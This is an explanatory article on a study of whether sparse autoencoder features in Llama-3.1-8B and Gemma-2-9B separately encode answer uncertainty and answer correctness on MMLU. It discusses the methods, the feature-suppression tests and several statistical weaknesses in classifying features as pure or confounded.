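# Uncertainty features and correctness features in sparse autoencoders of language models

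## Uncertainty, correctness and sparse autoencoder features

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each answer letter. The spread of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty, and the model is correct if its most probable letter matches the answer key. Uncertainty and error tend to occur together, so developers use uncertainty as a warning of error, although a model can also be correct when it is uncertain or wrong when it is confident.

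*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same internal features are active when a model is unsure and when it is wrong, using two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. If they are, reducing uncertainty by intervening on those features might also reduce errors. If not, an intervention could make a model more confident while leaving just as many of its answers wrong. There is some reason to expect that a model's internals can help answer this question, because *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states and other internal quantities separate right answers from wrong ones, often more reliably than anything in the model's output.

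### Output entropy and the four groups

Output entropy is the Shannon entropy of the model's probabilities over the possible answers. For four options with probabilities p₁ to p₄,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The four probabilities sum to one, so the calculation excludes any probability the model assigns to other tokens.

If a model puts 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the other three, the first term contributes about 0.03 nats and the others about 0.046 each, for a total of 0.17. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.28 nats. The maximum is log 4, or 1.39 nats, when all four options have a probability of 0.25. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of equally likely options, which is about 1.2 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. Entropy can also differ between distributions with the same top probability. It is 0.69 nats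 when a model is split evenly between two options, and 1.24 when it puts 0.5 on one option and spreads the rest evenly over the other three.

An answer is correct if the model's most probable option matches the answer key. Sorting answers by correctness and by high or low entropy gives four groups. The example questions and probabilities below are invented.

| Group | Example question | Model's probabilities | Entropy |
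|---|---|---|---|
| Confident-correct | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | 0.97 on Mercury (right) | 0.17 |
| Confident-incorrect | Which city is the capital of Australia? | 0.97 on Sydney (the key is Canberra) | 0.17 |
| Uncertain-correct | In what year did the mathematician Évariste Galois die? | 0.4 on 1832 (right), the rest over three other years | 1.28 |
| Uncertain-incorrect | Which element has atomic number 71? | 0.4 on hafnium, 0.3 on lutetium (the key) | 1.28 |

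The Mercury and Sydney answers have the same entropy because the formula depends only on the set of probabilities. Moving the 0.97 from a right option to a wrong one doesn't change the entropy. Answers like the Sydney one are confident errors, and no threshold on output entropy can distinguish them from equally confident correct answers. The researcher has to choose the cut-off between "confident" and "uncertain".

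The existence of four groups does not show that uncertainty and error have separate causes, because even a perfectly calibrated model would produce all four. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with probability 0.8 are right. Such a model gets 3 of every 100 answers wrong when it gives them with probability 0.97, and 40 of every 100 right when it gives them with probability 0.4. Whether the causes are separate is a question about the model's internals, and output statistics alone can't answer it.

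### Other meanings of confidence

Two quantities other than output entropy are also called confidence. Spoken confidence is what a model states when asked how sure it is. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer to a four-option question and asks it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Self-judgement is the model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether its answer is correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) gives the example of a model that computes 14 × 14 as 197 and then assigns a probability of 0.86 to "Yes".

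Researchers usually compare such signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. For entropy, the sign has to be flipped first, since a low value is supposed to indicate a correct answer. When AUROC is computed over many questions pooled together, a score can do well merely by picking out hard questions, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out.

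AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged but make well-calibrated scores miscalibrated, so calibration needs a separate measure. Expected calibration error, ideally zero, groups answers by confidence into bins, commonly ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across them.

The signals differ on these measures. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on about 7,200 trivia questions, of which it answered 75.5% correctly. Spoken confidence and the log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76, but calibration error was 0.13 for spoken confidence and 0.20 for log-probability. When judging its own answers, the model confirmed 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones.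 Among the wrong answers, token log-probability predicted the model's verdict no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), whereas spoken confidence reached 0.737.

Answer probabilities also shift with the wording around the question. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five open models and four datasets. The probability of the answer's tokens had a mean AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Verbalized confidence for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, so the prompt can change which signal has the higher AUROC. A result about output entropy therefore applies to one signal under one prompt format, and it may not carry over to verbalized confidence.

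### From activations to features

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama and 42 in Gemma. At every token position, the model carries a vector, or list of numbers, from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream, and it has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token embedding (the vector that stands for the input token) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final sum. The stream's value at a given layer and position is called an activation.

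Single entries of an activation rarely mean anything on their own. The leading explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries, by giving each concept a direction in the space and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. It has two parts:

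z = σ(Ex + b) (encoder)

x̂ = Dz + c (decoder)

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds a bias b and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output, z, has one number per feature. The decoder multiplies z by a matrix D and adds a bias c to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the squared error between x and x̂ small while keeping z sparse.

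A feature has a strength and a direction. The strength of feature i is the entry zᵢ, which varies from input to input and is usually zero. Its direction is the i-th column of D, written dᵢ here, and stays fixed after training. Written out, the reconstruction is x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with only the active features contributing. (Patel and colleagues call the directions the rows of the decoder matrix, but in their own formula, as in this one, they are the columns.)

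Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so most studies use published ones. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, including a version with 32,768 features per layer, eight times the length of the activation vector. During training, its TopK rule keeps only the 50 strongest features. After training, a fixed threshold replaces that rule, and about 50 features are active on average, or 0.15% of the dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for Gemma 2. The smallest ones for the 9B model have 16,384 features per layer. Each feature is active only above its own threshold, which is learned in training, and a penalty on the number of active features keeps that number low. Across all layers, these SAEs have about 1.05 million features for Llama and 688,000 for Gemma. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma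 3 models, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes.

The training objective rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction, so a feature need not correspond to a concept in the model. Lieberum and colleagues call a dictionary entry a "latent" to distinguish it from the concepts the model may hold. When He and colleagues inspected a sample of Llama Scope features by hand, about 10% had no discernible pattern. What a feature covers also depends on the size of the dictionary. In one case they examined, the wider version of Llama Scope had a feature for Brexit alone, while the closest match in the smaller version was a general feature for historical movements.

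An SAE's dictionary of features is also not unique. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, for a signal varying along a single direction, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct it perfectly, and that two of them can have active features pointing in almost unrelated directions. Real activations are much more complex, so the proof doesn't show that published dictionaries are arbitrary, but it does show that perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are the model's own units. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that rarely active features in SAEs for GPT-2, a small older model, often switch off when the same meaning is worded differently. The chance of staying on fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of features allowed to be active rose from 32 to 128. They call a feature "a candidate unit of analysis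 rather than a guaranteed semantic concept", and that description is about right for the features discussed below.

To say that a feature goes with uncertainty, or with error, is to say that its strength differs between groups of answers. The standard measure of how much is Cohen's d:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / s

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the feature's mean strengths in the two groups and s is their pooled standard deviation. Means of 0.8 and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6 give d = 0.5, half a standard deviation apart. If the strengths in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, that would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.64. SAE features are mostly zero, so the conversion is rough, but it is a useful reminder that a difference can be statistically secure and still leave the groups heavily overlapping.

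### Suppression

A difference in how strongly a feature activates is a correlation, and a strongly active feature may have little effect on the output. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much removing it changed the output, on a pair of example prompts in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a feature to find out what it does.

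Suppression sets a feature's strength to zero during the model's computation and lets the computation continue. Patel and colleagues do this at the final token of the question, in four steps:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and encode the activation x with the SAE, which gives the strengths z and the ordinary reconstruction x̂.
2. Set the target feature's entry in z to zero and leave the other entries alone.
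3. Decode the altered list into a second reconstruction, x̂′.
4. Add the difference x̂′ − x̂ to the original activation x, and let the remaining layers run on the result.

The last step is needed because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 between reconstruction and original, with a normalised squared error of 0.21, for one Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Passing the reconstruction itself to the next layer would remove whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct along with the target feature, and any change in the answers could come from either. Adding only the difference to the original activation keeps the part the SAE fails to reconstruct.

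For example, suppose x = (3, 2, 1) and the SAE has two active features, one with direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 2.5, the other with direction (0, 1, 0) and strength 2. With biases at zero, the reconstruction is (2.5, 2, 0), which misses 0.5 of the first entry and all of the third. Suppressing the first feature changes the reconstruction to (0, 2, 0), a difference of (−2.5, 0, 0). Adding this difference to x gives (0.5, 2, 1), and the model continues from there. The third entry stays at 1 even though the SAE did not represent it.

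In general, everything except the target feature cancels, and the procedure reduces to x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ, the form that Tiwari and colleagues use. Suppressing a feature therefore has no effect on inputs where it is inactive, and if no feature is suppressed, x′ is exactly x. Patel and colleagues report that, in a control, encoding and decoding without suppression left accuracy and entropy unchanged. The procedure they describe guarantees this result algebraically, so the control checks the code but does not measure the quality of the SAE.

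Suppression is less precise than the formula implies. In the toy case, 0.5 of the first entry remained because the SAE's feature did not account for it. Other features with overlapping directions can also carry part of the same information. Suppression can also add a component that the original activation lacked. In the construction behind the non-uniqueness proof, two features each point partly sideways from the true signal, and their sideways parts cancel when both are active. Zeroing one feature leaves the other's sideways part in the activation. A drop in accuracy after suppression could therefore reflect this added component as well as the loss of something the model was using.

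## Sorting features by comparing groups of answers

To decide which features to suppress, Patel and colleagues first look for features whose strength differs between the four groups of answers. They run the same procedure on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

### The questions and the entropy cut-offs

The questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Patel and colleagues split its 14,042 test questions into a discovery half and a validation half of about 7,021 each. They found and selected features on the discovery half, then measured the effect of suppressing them on the validation half. If they had used the same questions for both steps, they might have selected a feature because suppressing it happened to help on those questions, and then mistaken that chance improvement for a real effect. They considered MMLU's own validation set of 1,531 questions too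 small for reliable screening. They also left out MMLU's auxiliary training questions to avoid contaminating later tests on other benchmarks.

For each question, they record correctness and output entropy, and they encode the residual stream at every layer with that layer's SAE. The paper doesn't specify which token position they encode, but it is presumably the final token, where they later suppress features.

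An answer counts as confident if its entropy is below the 25th percentile of the discovery half, and as uncertain if its entropy is above the 75th. This gives about 1,755 answers in each group. Patel and colleagues drop the roughly 3,510 answers in between because they want two clearly separated groups that are still large enough for a statistical test.

The percentile cut-offs are set separately for each model. On the validation half, without any intervention, mean entropy is 0.824 nats for Llama and 0.529 for Gemma, so an entropy that counts as uncertain for Gemma could fall in the middle half for Llama. The cut-offs fix how many answers count as confident or uncertain, but the number of correct answers in each group depends on the model, and the paper does not report the sizes of the four resulting groups. As an invented example, a model that got 90% of its confident answers and 40% of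 its uncertain ones right would have about 1,580 confident-correct answers, 176 confident errors, 702 uncertain-correct answers and 1,053 uncertain-incorrect ones. Confident errors are probably the smallest group in the real data too, which makes differences involving them harder to detect.

### The two comparisons

The uncertainty comparison is between uncertain-correct and confident-correct answers. All of these answers are correct, so correctness can't explain a difference in a feature's strength. The incorrectness comparison is between confident errors and confident-correct answers. All of these answers have low entropy, so uncertainty can't easily explain a difference, although the errors may still have somewhat higher entropy than the correct answers within the confident quarter.

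Neither comparison uses uncertain-incorrect answers, so they would miss a feature that was active only when the model was both unsure and wrong.

For each feature, Patel and colleagues apply the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the activation strengths from both groups together. The test's p-value is the probability of a difference in ranks at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not differ. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUROC for telling the two groups apart, with ties counting half. Patel and colleagues also compute Cohen's d. A feature passes a comparison if p is below 0.05 and d is positive, meaning that the feature is more active on the uncertain or the wrong answers.

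Suppose a feature always has the same strength when active, and is active on 6% of the 702 uncertain-correct answers and 2% of the 1,580 confident-correct ones. The AUROC is only 0.52, since most pairs are ties at zero, and d is about 0.23. But with groups this large, p is far below 0.05, so the feature passes the uncertainty comparison. If it is also active on 3% of the 176 confident errors, that is about five answers, compared with three or four at a 2% rate. The feature doesn't pass the incorrectness comparison, so it counts as a pure uncertainty feature.

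The two results together determine the category:

| More active on uncertain-correct answers | More active on confident errors | Category | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 |
| No | Yes | Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 |
| Yes | Yes | Confounded | 102 | 934 |

The counts exclude features that pass neither comparison. Because d must be positive, they also exclude features that are more active on confident-correct answers than on both other groups. Any feature that signals confidence or correctness directly is therefore left out. "No" in the table can also mean a significant decrease, so a feature that became more active with uncertainty and less active on confident errors would still count as pure uncertainty.

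### What "pure" means

Patel and colleagues call a feature "pure" if it passes one of the two comparisons but not the other. They note that a pure uncertainty feature may also encode other things, such as the question's difficulty or subject.

The groups contain different questions. If a model is often unsure about law, a feature that is active on legal text will tend to be more active on uncertain-correct answers, even if it has nothing to do with uncertainty. Holding correctness fixed does not remove this difference. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem for correctness by using TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions with both right and wrong answers. They compare the model's activations on a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so subject and difficulty are the same. However, these answers come from the dataset rather than from the model,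 whereas Patel and colleagues study the model's own choices.

Calling a feature "pure" also relies on a difference not being statistically significant, which is weaker than evidence of no difference. Moving the entropy cut-offs changes the category of many features.

### How many features there are

Llama has 1,057 features across the three categories, or 0.1% of its roughly 1.05 million SAE features. Gemma has 12,478, or 1.8% of 688,000. Gemma's rate is about 18 times as high, but the three categories make up similar shares of the total in both models: pure uncertainty features are 66% in Llama and 62% in Gemma, pure incorrectness features 24% and 30%, and confounded features 10% and 7%.

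Patel and colleagues attribute the difference in numbers to the training and architecture of the SAEs. That is plausible, and if so, the counts depend on the SAEs as well as the language models. The counts may also change with the choice of SAE within one model. Lieberum and colleagues released several Gemma Scope SAEs for each layer, which differ in how many features are active at once, and Patel and colleagues don't specify which of these they used. They also don't give the wording of the prompt or say whether the Mann-Whitney test was one-sided or two-sided. Anyone repeating the study would have to choose these settings and probably wouldn't get exactly 700 or 7,766.

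In Llama, 357 features are more active on confident errors, and 102 of them (29%) are also more active on uncertain-correct answers. In Gemma, the overlap is 934 of 4,712 (20%). By this test, most features associated with confident errors show no significant increase with uncertainty.

The overlap is still much larger than chance would produce. If passing one comparison were independent of passing the other, the expected number of confounded features would be less than one for Llama and about 60 for Gemma. This calculation exaggerates the excess because it includes features that are never active on these questions, which could not pass either comparison. The two comparisons also share the confident-correct group, so a feature that happens to be weak there is more likely to pass both. Even so, the two signals seem likely to be connected.

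### Effect sizes and depth

Patel and colleagues plot the largest effect size (d) in each layer against normalised depth (the layer's index divided by the number of layers). In both models and all three categories, effects are negligible in the first third of the network, moderate in the middle third and largest in the final third. Pure uncertainty features reach a d above 6, while pure incorrectness and confounded features stay below 0.8.

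A d of 6 means far more separation than a d of 0.8. If the strengths in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the means would misplace about one answer in 740 when d is 6, and about one in three when d is 0.8. A feature that was simply on or off would need to be on for about 97.5% of uncertain-correct answers and 2.5% of confident-correct ones to reach a d of 6. The plotted values are peaks, so a typical pure uncertainty feature may have a much smaller d.

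Confounded features have low values partly because each has two effect sizes, one per comparison, and Patel and colleagues use the smaller. A feature with a d of 5 for uncertainty and 0.4 for incorrectness would appear in the plot at 0.4. Confounded features could therefore track uncertainty much more strongly than they appear to in the plot.

The features are less concentrated in late layers than their effect sizes are. For the suppression tests, Patel and colleagues take at most five features per layer from each category, ranked by effect size. All 102 of Llama's confounded features remain after this step, so no layer has more than five of them, and they must span at least 21 of the 32 layers.

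An effect size above 6 is less surprising here than it would be in most fields, because the model's output defines the groups and late layers nearly determine that output. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) explains that a transformer normalises the residual stream after its last layer and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token. Applying the softmax function to the logits of the four answer letters gives the probabilities from which Patel and colleagues calculate entropy. Each SAE that He and colleagues trained on Llama's residual stream encodes it after one layer. The last SAE therefore encodes the vector that produces the logits, so entropy is a fixed function of its input.

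If the top letter's logit exceeds the other three by 4, its probability is 0.95 and the entropy is 0.26 nats. With a gap of 1, the probability is 0.48 and the entropy is 1.27 nats. A late feature whose strength followed this gap would separate uncertain from confident answers almost perfectly, especially since the comparison leaves out the middle half of the questions. Correctness also depends on the answer key, which is not part of the model. A feature could reach a d of 6 in the incorrectness comparison only if the model had nearly complete information about which of its confident answers were wrong.

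Layers before the last one determine much of the output. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran models on two versions of a question with the right answer under different letters, then copied the activation at the final token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the output of layer 24 of 32 was enough to switch the predicted letter, while copying from earlier layers had little or no effect. Later layers mostly raised the chosen letter's score. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar pattern at different layers. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) reports that probes on two other models could identify the letter at the answer position only in later layers. Probes on middle layers could already identify which option the model had chosen slightly earlier in the prompt, right after the last option.

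*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) reports that, in all but one of the models tested, predictions made with higher confidence became fixed at earlier layers. Halfway through the network, a model's answer may therefore be fixed for many of the questions it answers confidently, but not for those it is uncertain about. This would produce moderate uncertainty effects in the middle layers and large ones later, as in the results for Llama and Gemma.

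It is less clear why the effects of pure incorrectness features also grow with depth. Cho and colleagues trained probes to tell right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, and the best probe in Llama-3.1-8B was at layer 16 of 32, with an AUROC of 0.92. The two results are compatible because a probe can combine information from the whole activation, while the effect sizes describe one feature at a time. The strongest feature's effect can grow in late layers even if the activation as a whole contains no more information about correctness.

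### Searches with a single label

Earlier searches for such features used one label per answer, usually whether it was right. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked chat models about films, cities, songs and basketball players, removed the refusals and ranked SAE features by how differently they activated on right and wrong answers. The best feature in Gemma 2B IT predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it was active where information was unknown or undisclosed, such as in news reports of a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Ferrando and colleagues described it as representing uncertainty, although they had found it by comparing right and wrong answers.

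In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) applied a similar method to Python programs written by Gemma-2-2B. They labelled a program correct if it passed all three of its tests, and they described the features with the largest differences as encoding the model's confidence about correctness. Their best features had AUROCs of only about 0.6.

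Patel and colleagues argue that a search of this kind would label both confounded features and pure incorrectness features "correctness-related", without distinguishing between them. It would also give many pure uncertainty features that label. In the invented example above, 1,053 of the 1,229 wrong answers are uncertain (86%), compared with 702 of the 2,282 right ones (31%). A feature that is active on every uncertain answer and no confident one would therefore be active on 86% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones, and a search by correctness would rank it near the top. It would show no difference in the incorrectness comparison, because it is inactive on every confident answer. Ferrando and colleagues did not sort the answers by entropy, so their feature could belong to any of the three categories.

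## Do the three categories hold up?

Sorting features into three categories avoids the main fault of a search with a single label, but the categories are only as reliable as the two comparisons they are based on. A feature can end up in the wrong category for several reasons, most of which Patel and colleagues could check with data they already have.

### The unused fourth group

Patel and colleagues give no reason for leaving the uncertain-incorrect answers out of both comparisons. That group probably contains most of the wrong answers. In the invented example with 176 confident errors and 1,053 uncertain-incorrect answers, the incorrectness comparison uses only 14% of the errors.

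Three invented features show what this can hide. The table gives each feature's mean strength in the four groups, assuming every difference is significant.

| Feature | Confident-correct | Confident-incorrect | Uncertain-correct | Uncertain-incorrect | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Confounded |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | None |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Confounded |

The average effect of uncertainty is the difference between uncertain and confident answers, averaged over right and wrong ones. For X, uncertainty adds 2 among right answers and nothing among wrong ones. For Y, it adds nothing among right answers and 2 among wrong ones. For Z, it adds 1 in both cases. The average effect of uncertainty is therefore 1 for all three features, and so is the average effect of error.

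Even so, the features behave differently. X is active whenever the model is uncertain or wrong, and is no more active when the model is both. Y becomes more active only when the model is both. Uncertainty and error each raise Z's activation by the same amount. The two comparisons put X and Z in the same category and do not detect Y.

An analysis of all four groups can separate them. Let U be 1 for uncertain answers and 0 for confident ones, and let W be 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones. A feature's mean strength is then

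z = b₀ + b₁U + b₂W + b₃UW

The terms b₁ and b₂ are the two differences that Patel and colleagues test. The interaction term, b₃, is the effect of error among uncertain answers minus the effect of error among confident ones. It is (3 − 3) − (3 − 1) = −2 for X, (3 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 2 for Y, and (3 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 0 for Z. Lu fits a model of the same form to hidden states but uses self-judgement instead of entropy.

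The pure categories have the same problem. Features with means of (1, 1, 3, 3), (1, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3, 5), in the order of the table, would all count as pure uncertainty features, but only the first is unrelated to correctness. The second is active only on uncertain answers that are right, and the third is most active on uncertain answers that are wrong.

### One reference group for both comparisons

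Both comparisons use the confident-correct answers as their reference, so a feature can pass both just by being unusually inactive on that group. These answers tend to come from the easiest questions. Suppose a feature responds to long, convoluted questions, which the model rarely answers both confidently and correctly. Like X, the feature will be more active in the other three groups, and it will count as confounded even if it has nothing to do with uncertainty or error.

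The fourth group can show that a feature follows the pattern of X rather than Z, but a feature that has low activation on easy questions could have the same four means as one that signals "unsure or wrong". To tell them apart, a researcher has to hold the question fixed, as Lu does by comparing the model's right and wrong answers to the same question.

A feature can also activate less than usual on the reference group by chance, which shifts both comparisons in the same direction. *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (Molloy, White and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group, where a false positive for one treatment makes a false positive for another more likely.

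The size of this effect depends on the group sizes. If all three groups were equally large, the two test statistics would correlate at 0.5. A feature with no real differences that passed one comparison would then have about an 18% chance of passing the other, instead of 2.5%. With the invented group sizes (1,580 confident-correct answers, 702 uncertain-correct and 176 confident errors), the correlation falls to 0.18 and the chance to 6%. In Llama, 29% of the features that pass the incorrectness comparison also pass the uncertainty comparison. Shared sampling error therefore probably explains only a small part of the overlap, and real differences between easy and hard questions are the greater concern.

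### Entropy differences within the confident group

The incorrectness comparison only sets an upper limit on entropy. Within the confident quarter, entropy can still differ between right and wrong answers, and that difference can matter a great deal. Suppose a calibrated model gives half of its confident answers a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.93, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other options. The entropies are 0.07 and 0.33 nats. The model gets 1% of the first half wrong and 7% of the second, so seven in eight confident errors have the higher entropy, compared with just under half of the confident-correct answers. A feature that followed entropy exactly, and had no other connection to correctness, would differ between confident errors and confident-correct answers with a Cohen's d of 0.79.

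The pure incorrectness and confounded features that Patel and colleagues found all have effect sizes below 0.8, so leftover entropy could in principle produce differences that large. The feature in this example would also pass the uncertainty comparison, so it would count as confounded. The main effect of leftover entropy is probably to move features from the pure uncertainty category into the confounded one.

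Statisticians call this residual confounding. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* (Thoresen, 2019) shows that dividing a continuous variable into categories can also make an interaction appear where none exists. In one example, Thoresen modelled the lung function of 377 Norwegian medical students from their sex and height. The interaction between sex and height was not significant with height in centimetres, but it was significant (p = 0.03) when Thoresen split each sex at its 90th percentile for height. The split made it look as if being tall mattered less for women.

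The four-group analysis has the same weakness. The entropy gap between wrong and right answers may differ in size between the confident and uncertain quarters. A feature that tracked only entropy would then have a nonzero b₃.

One remedy is to match each confident error with a confident-correct answer that has almost the same entropy, say within 0.01 nats, and compare the feature's strength on the two. Confident-correct answers are probably much more common than confident errors, so most errors should have a close match.

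Another is regression on exact entropy, which replaces U in the equation above with the entropy, H. The regression estimates how much a feature's strength differs between wrong and right answers with the same entropy. It can use all 7,021 discovery questions, including the middle half that Patel and colleagues drop. It should allow for a curved relationship, because a feature may respond to entropy only above some level. It should also account for most strengths being zero.

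### Thousands of tests

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested thousands of features at p < 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests, and that this could affect their counts. If the test is two-sided, 5% of features with no real difference will have p < 0.05. Half of those will differ in the required direction, so 2.5% will pass by chance.

In Llama, 357 features pass the incorrectness comparison. Chance alone would produce that many if about 14,300 features with no real difference were tested (357 / 0.025). Those 14,300 would be 1.4% of Llama's SAE features, or about 450 per layer. About 50 features per layer are active on any one input, so 450 could easily be active often enough to test. For chance to produce Gemma's 4,712, about 188,000 such features would have to be tested, or 27% of Gemma's SAE features, which is less likely but possible. Patel and colleagues don't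 report how many features were testable in either model.

For very rare features, the false-positive rate can be higher than 2.5%. Standard software calculates the Mann-Whitney p-value from a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when a feature is almost never active. With 1,580 confident-correct answers and 176 confident errors, a feature active on only one answer passes whenever that answer is an error (p = 0.003), which happens 10% of the time by chance. Patel and colleagues don't mention a minimum level of activity for these comparisons.

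Chance is a weaker explanation for the other two categories. The same 14,300 features would produce another 357 false positives in the uncertainty comparison, but 802 Llama features pass it. With the invented group sizes, only about 21 features would pass both comparisons by chance, compared with the 102 confounded features found.

The usual correction is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this in three steps:

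1. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a target rate q, and find the largest rank k at which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m.
3. Accept the first k features and reject the rest.

With 14,300 tests and a target of 5%, 100 features pass only if the 100th smallest p-value is 0.00035 or less. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this procedure to select SAE features for eleven tasks.

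*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses another method, called knockoffs. It creates a synthetic copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. The original feature passes only if it predicts the label better than its copy by a large enough margin. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on the sentiment of film reviews. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 passed. The guarantee on that rate depends on how well the copies imitate the original features, and Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-curve model, which fits poorly when features are mostly zero.

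Neither correction shows what suppressing a feature will do. Guo and colleagues cite the study by Patel and colleagues as an example of selecting features by how their activity varies with behaviour, and they prove that such evidence doesn't generally determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations only in certain directions. An intervention can push an activation in a different direction, and the prompts give no information about how the model responds to that.

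Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt for Gemma-2-9B about the language that people speak in Turkey. Suppressing the feature that a standard importance score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while suppressing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

### Moving the entropy cut-offs

Patel and colleagues repeated the classification with a median split, counting every answer below the median entropy as confident and every one above it as uncertain. The median-split counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the reported percentage changes. "Kept" is the share of the original features that stayed in their category.

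| Category | Llama, quartiles | Llama, median | Llama, kept | Gemma, quartiles | Gemma, median | Gemma, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 320 | 38.7% | 7,766 | 5,500 | 61.1% |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 90 | 7.5% | 3,778 | 2,000 | 16.4% |
| Confounded | 102 | 470 | 90.2% | 934 | 2,700 | 63.1% |

The two cut-offs produce mostly different lists of pure incorrectness features in Llama. Only about 19 of the original 255 kept that label under the median split. The median split gives about 90 such features, so around 70 are new.

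Patel and colleagues conclude that the confounded category is robust and that the incorrectness signal is "more diffuse" than the others. They report that most pure incorrectness features moved into the confounded category instead of dropping out. They also argue that the quartile cut-offs select the incorrectness features most clearly distinct from confounded ones, and they use those features in their suppression tests.

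A less favourable reading is that many features were never pure. A feature may be labelled pure only because there were too few answers to detect a small difference in the second comparison. The median split uses twice as many answers, which makes small differences easier to detect. If the pure categories shrink whenever the sample grows, whether a feature is labelled pure depends partly on sample size.

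Weiner, Obermayer and Beule demonstrated this error with gene activity in *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* (2022). They drew two random groups of 40 people from a single dataset, half of them Covid-19 patients and half controls. Comparing patients with controls in each group separately, they found 431 genes that were significant only in the first group and 278 only in the second. The groups differed only by chance, and no gene showed a significant interaction, so it would have been wrong to call these genes group-specific. In the full dataset of 193 people, 46% of the first set and 36% of the second were significant, so many of these genes had been missed in one group.

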